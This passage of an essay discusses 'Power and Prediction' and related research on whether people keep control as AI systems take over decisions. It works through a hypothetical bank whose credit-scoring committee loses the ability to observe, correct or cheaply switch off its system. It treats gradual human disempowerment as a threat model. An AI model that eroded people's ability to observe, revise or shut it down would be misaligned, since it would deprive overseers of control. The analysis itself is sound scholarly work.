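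Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the economic effects of AI could affect political power. Larger firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems summarise the news can influence what voters hear about. If AI also reduces the rewards for education, fewer people may acquire the skills that help them participate in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this last effect as an open question, and they think the political danger depends more on how accountable power is than on how centralised it is.

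Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI taking control. So even if Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right that machines hold no power, the power some people lose need not pass to others. If nobody at the bank understands why its scoring model refuses boat repairers, the officers have lost that decision without the committee gaining it.

### Who can still change the objective

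The remaining disagreement is about whether the people who set an objective can understand it, revise it and get the revision carried out. Chin and colleagues offer a way to check. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which has four requirements. People must be able to set and reset their goals. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, and enough variety in their responses to handle obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must also have goals that fit theirs well enough.

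The bank's committee easily meets the first requirement, since it can reset the cut-off by typing in a new number. It is less able to observe results, because its reports cover only the loans it made, not the ones it refused. It has one response for 400 different places, and its vendor may have other aims. The committee may therefore control the bank's default rate but not whether the bank does well in small towns. Chin and colleagues stress that control always depends on who has it and at what level.

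The committee could fix these weaknesses by testing a higher cut-off in 20 branches, lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and counting the deposits that follow. Five people who did this would hold more power over lending than the bank's executives ever had over 400 officers, even if they never read an application. The argument of *Power and Prediction* is convincing for a committee that works this way.

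The claim that judgment brings power is less convincing if the committee learns about its options only from the system. If the vendor's software forecasts the profit from each cut-off without counting deposits, the committee never learns that lending more in small towns would be profitable. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb advises firms to decide which outcomes they want before they meet vendors, who will otherwise "convince you that their outcomes are the ones you want to see". He describes an AI manager at a large healthcare organisation who hears 20 or more pitches a week and accepts one or two. That manager knows which decisions his colleagues want to keep and who would resist a change, and he didn't learn this from a vendor. Even a well-informed committee has less power if rivals would take its customers as soon as it changed its policy.

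One reply to the disempowerment argument is that people will still own the machines. Shareholders can dismiss the committee whether or not the bank needs their labour, and income from owning AI could replace lost wages. This is a good reason to expect some people to keep power, but it doesn't help those who own little and live on their wages. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy traces control over AI to the data, hardware, expertise and energy it requires, and argues that the public should control its objectives democratically.

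Law offers broader protection, because a right can be enforceable even if nobody needs the holder's work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect merger control, privacy rules and professional licensing to limit centralisation even where it would be efficient. Courts can also look past who formally makes a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. According to the disempowerment argument, however, legislators and regulators depend on the same economy, and may come to need citizens less and AI companies more. Legal rights are therefore a stronger reply to this argument where regulators can examine a system without relying on its supplier's account of it.

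People can also switch a system off, but how much power this gives them depends on what it would cost. In the 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues, people leave some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Taking those decisions back later may be expensive. Suppose a flaw in the bank's objective loses it $3 million a year. While the officers still work there, returning to the old arrangement costs $2 million, which the bank recovers in eight months. Once the officers have retired and the bank has closed their branches, returning costs $30 million, or ten years of losses. The committee has the same right to switch the system off in both cases, but in the second it would probably put up with the flaw. The bank could keep officers with full discretion in 20 branches. This would cost money every year, but the bank would have people to rebuild from and could keep comparing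 their decisions with the machine's.
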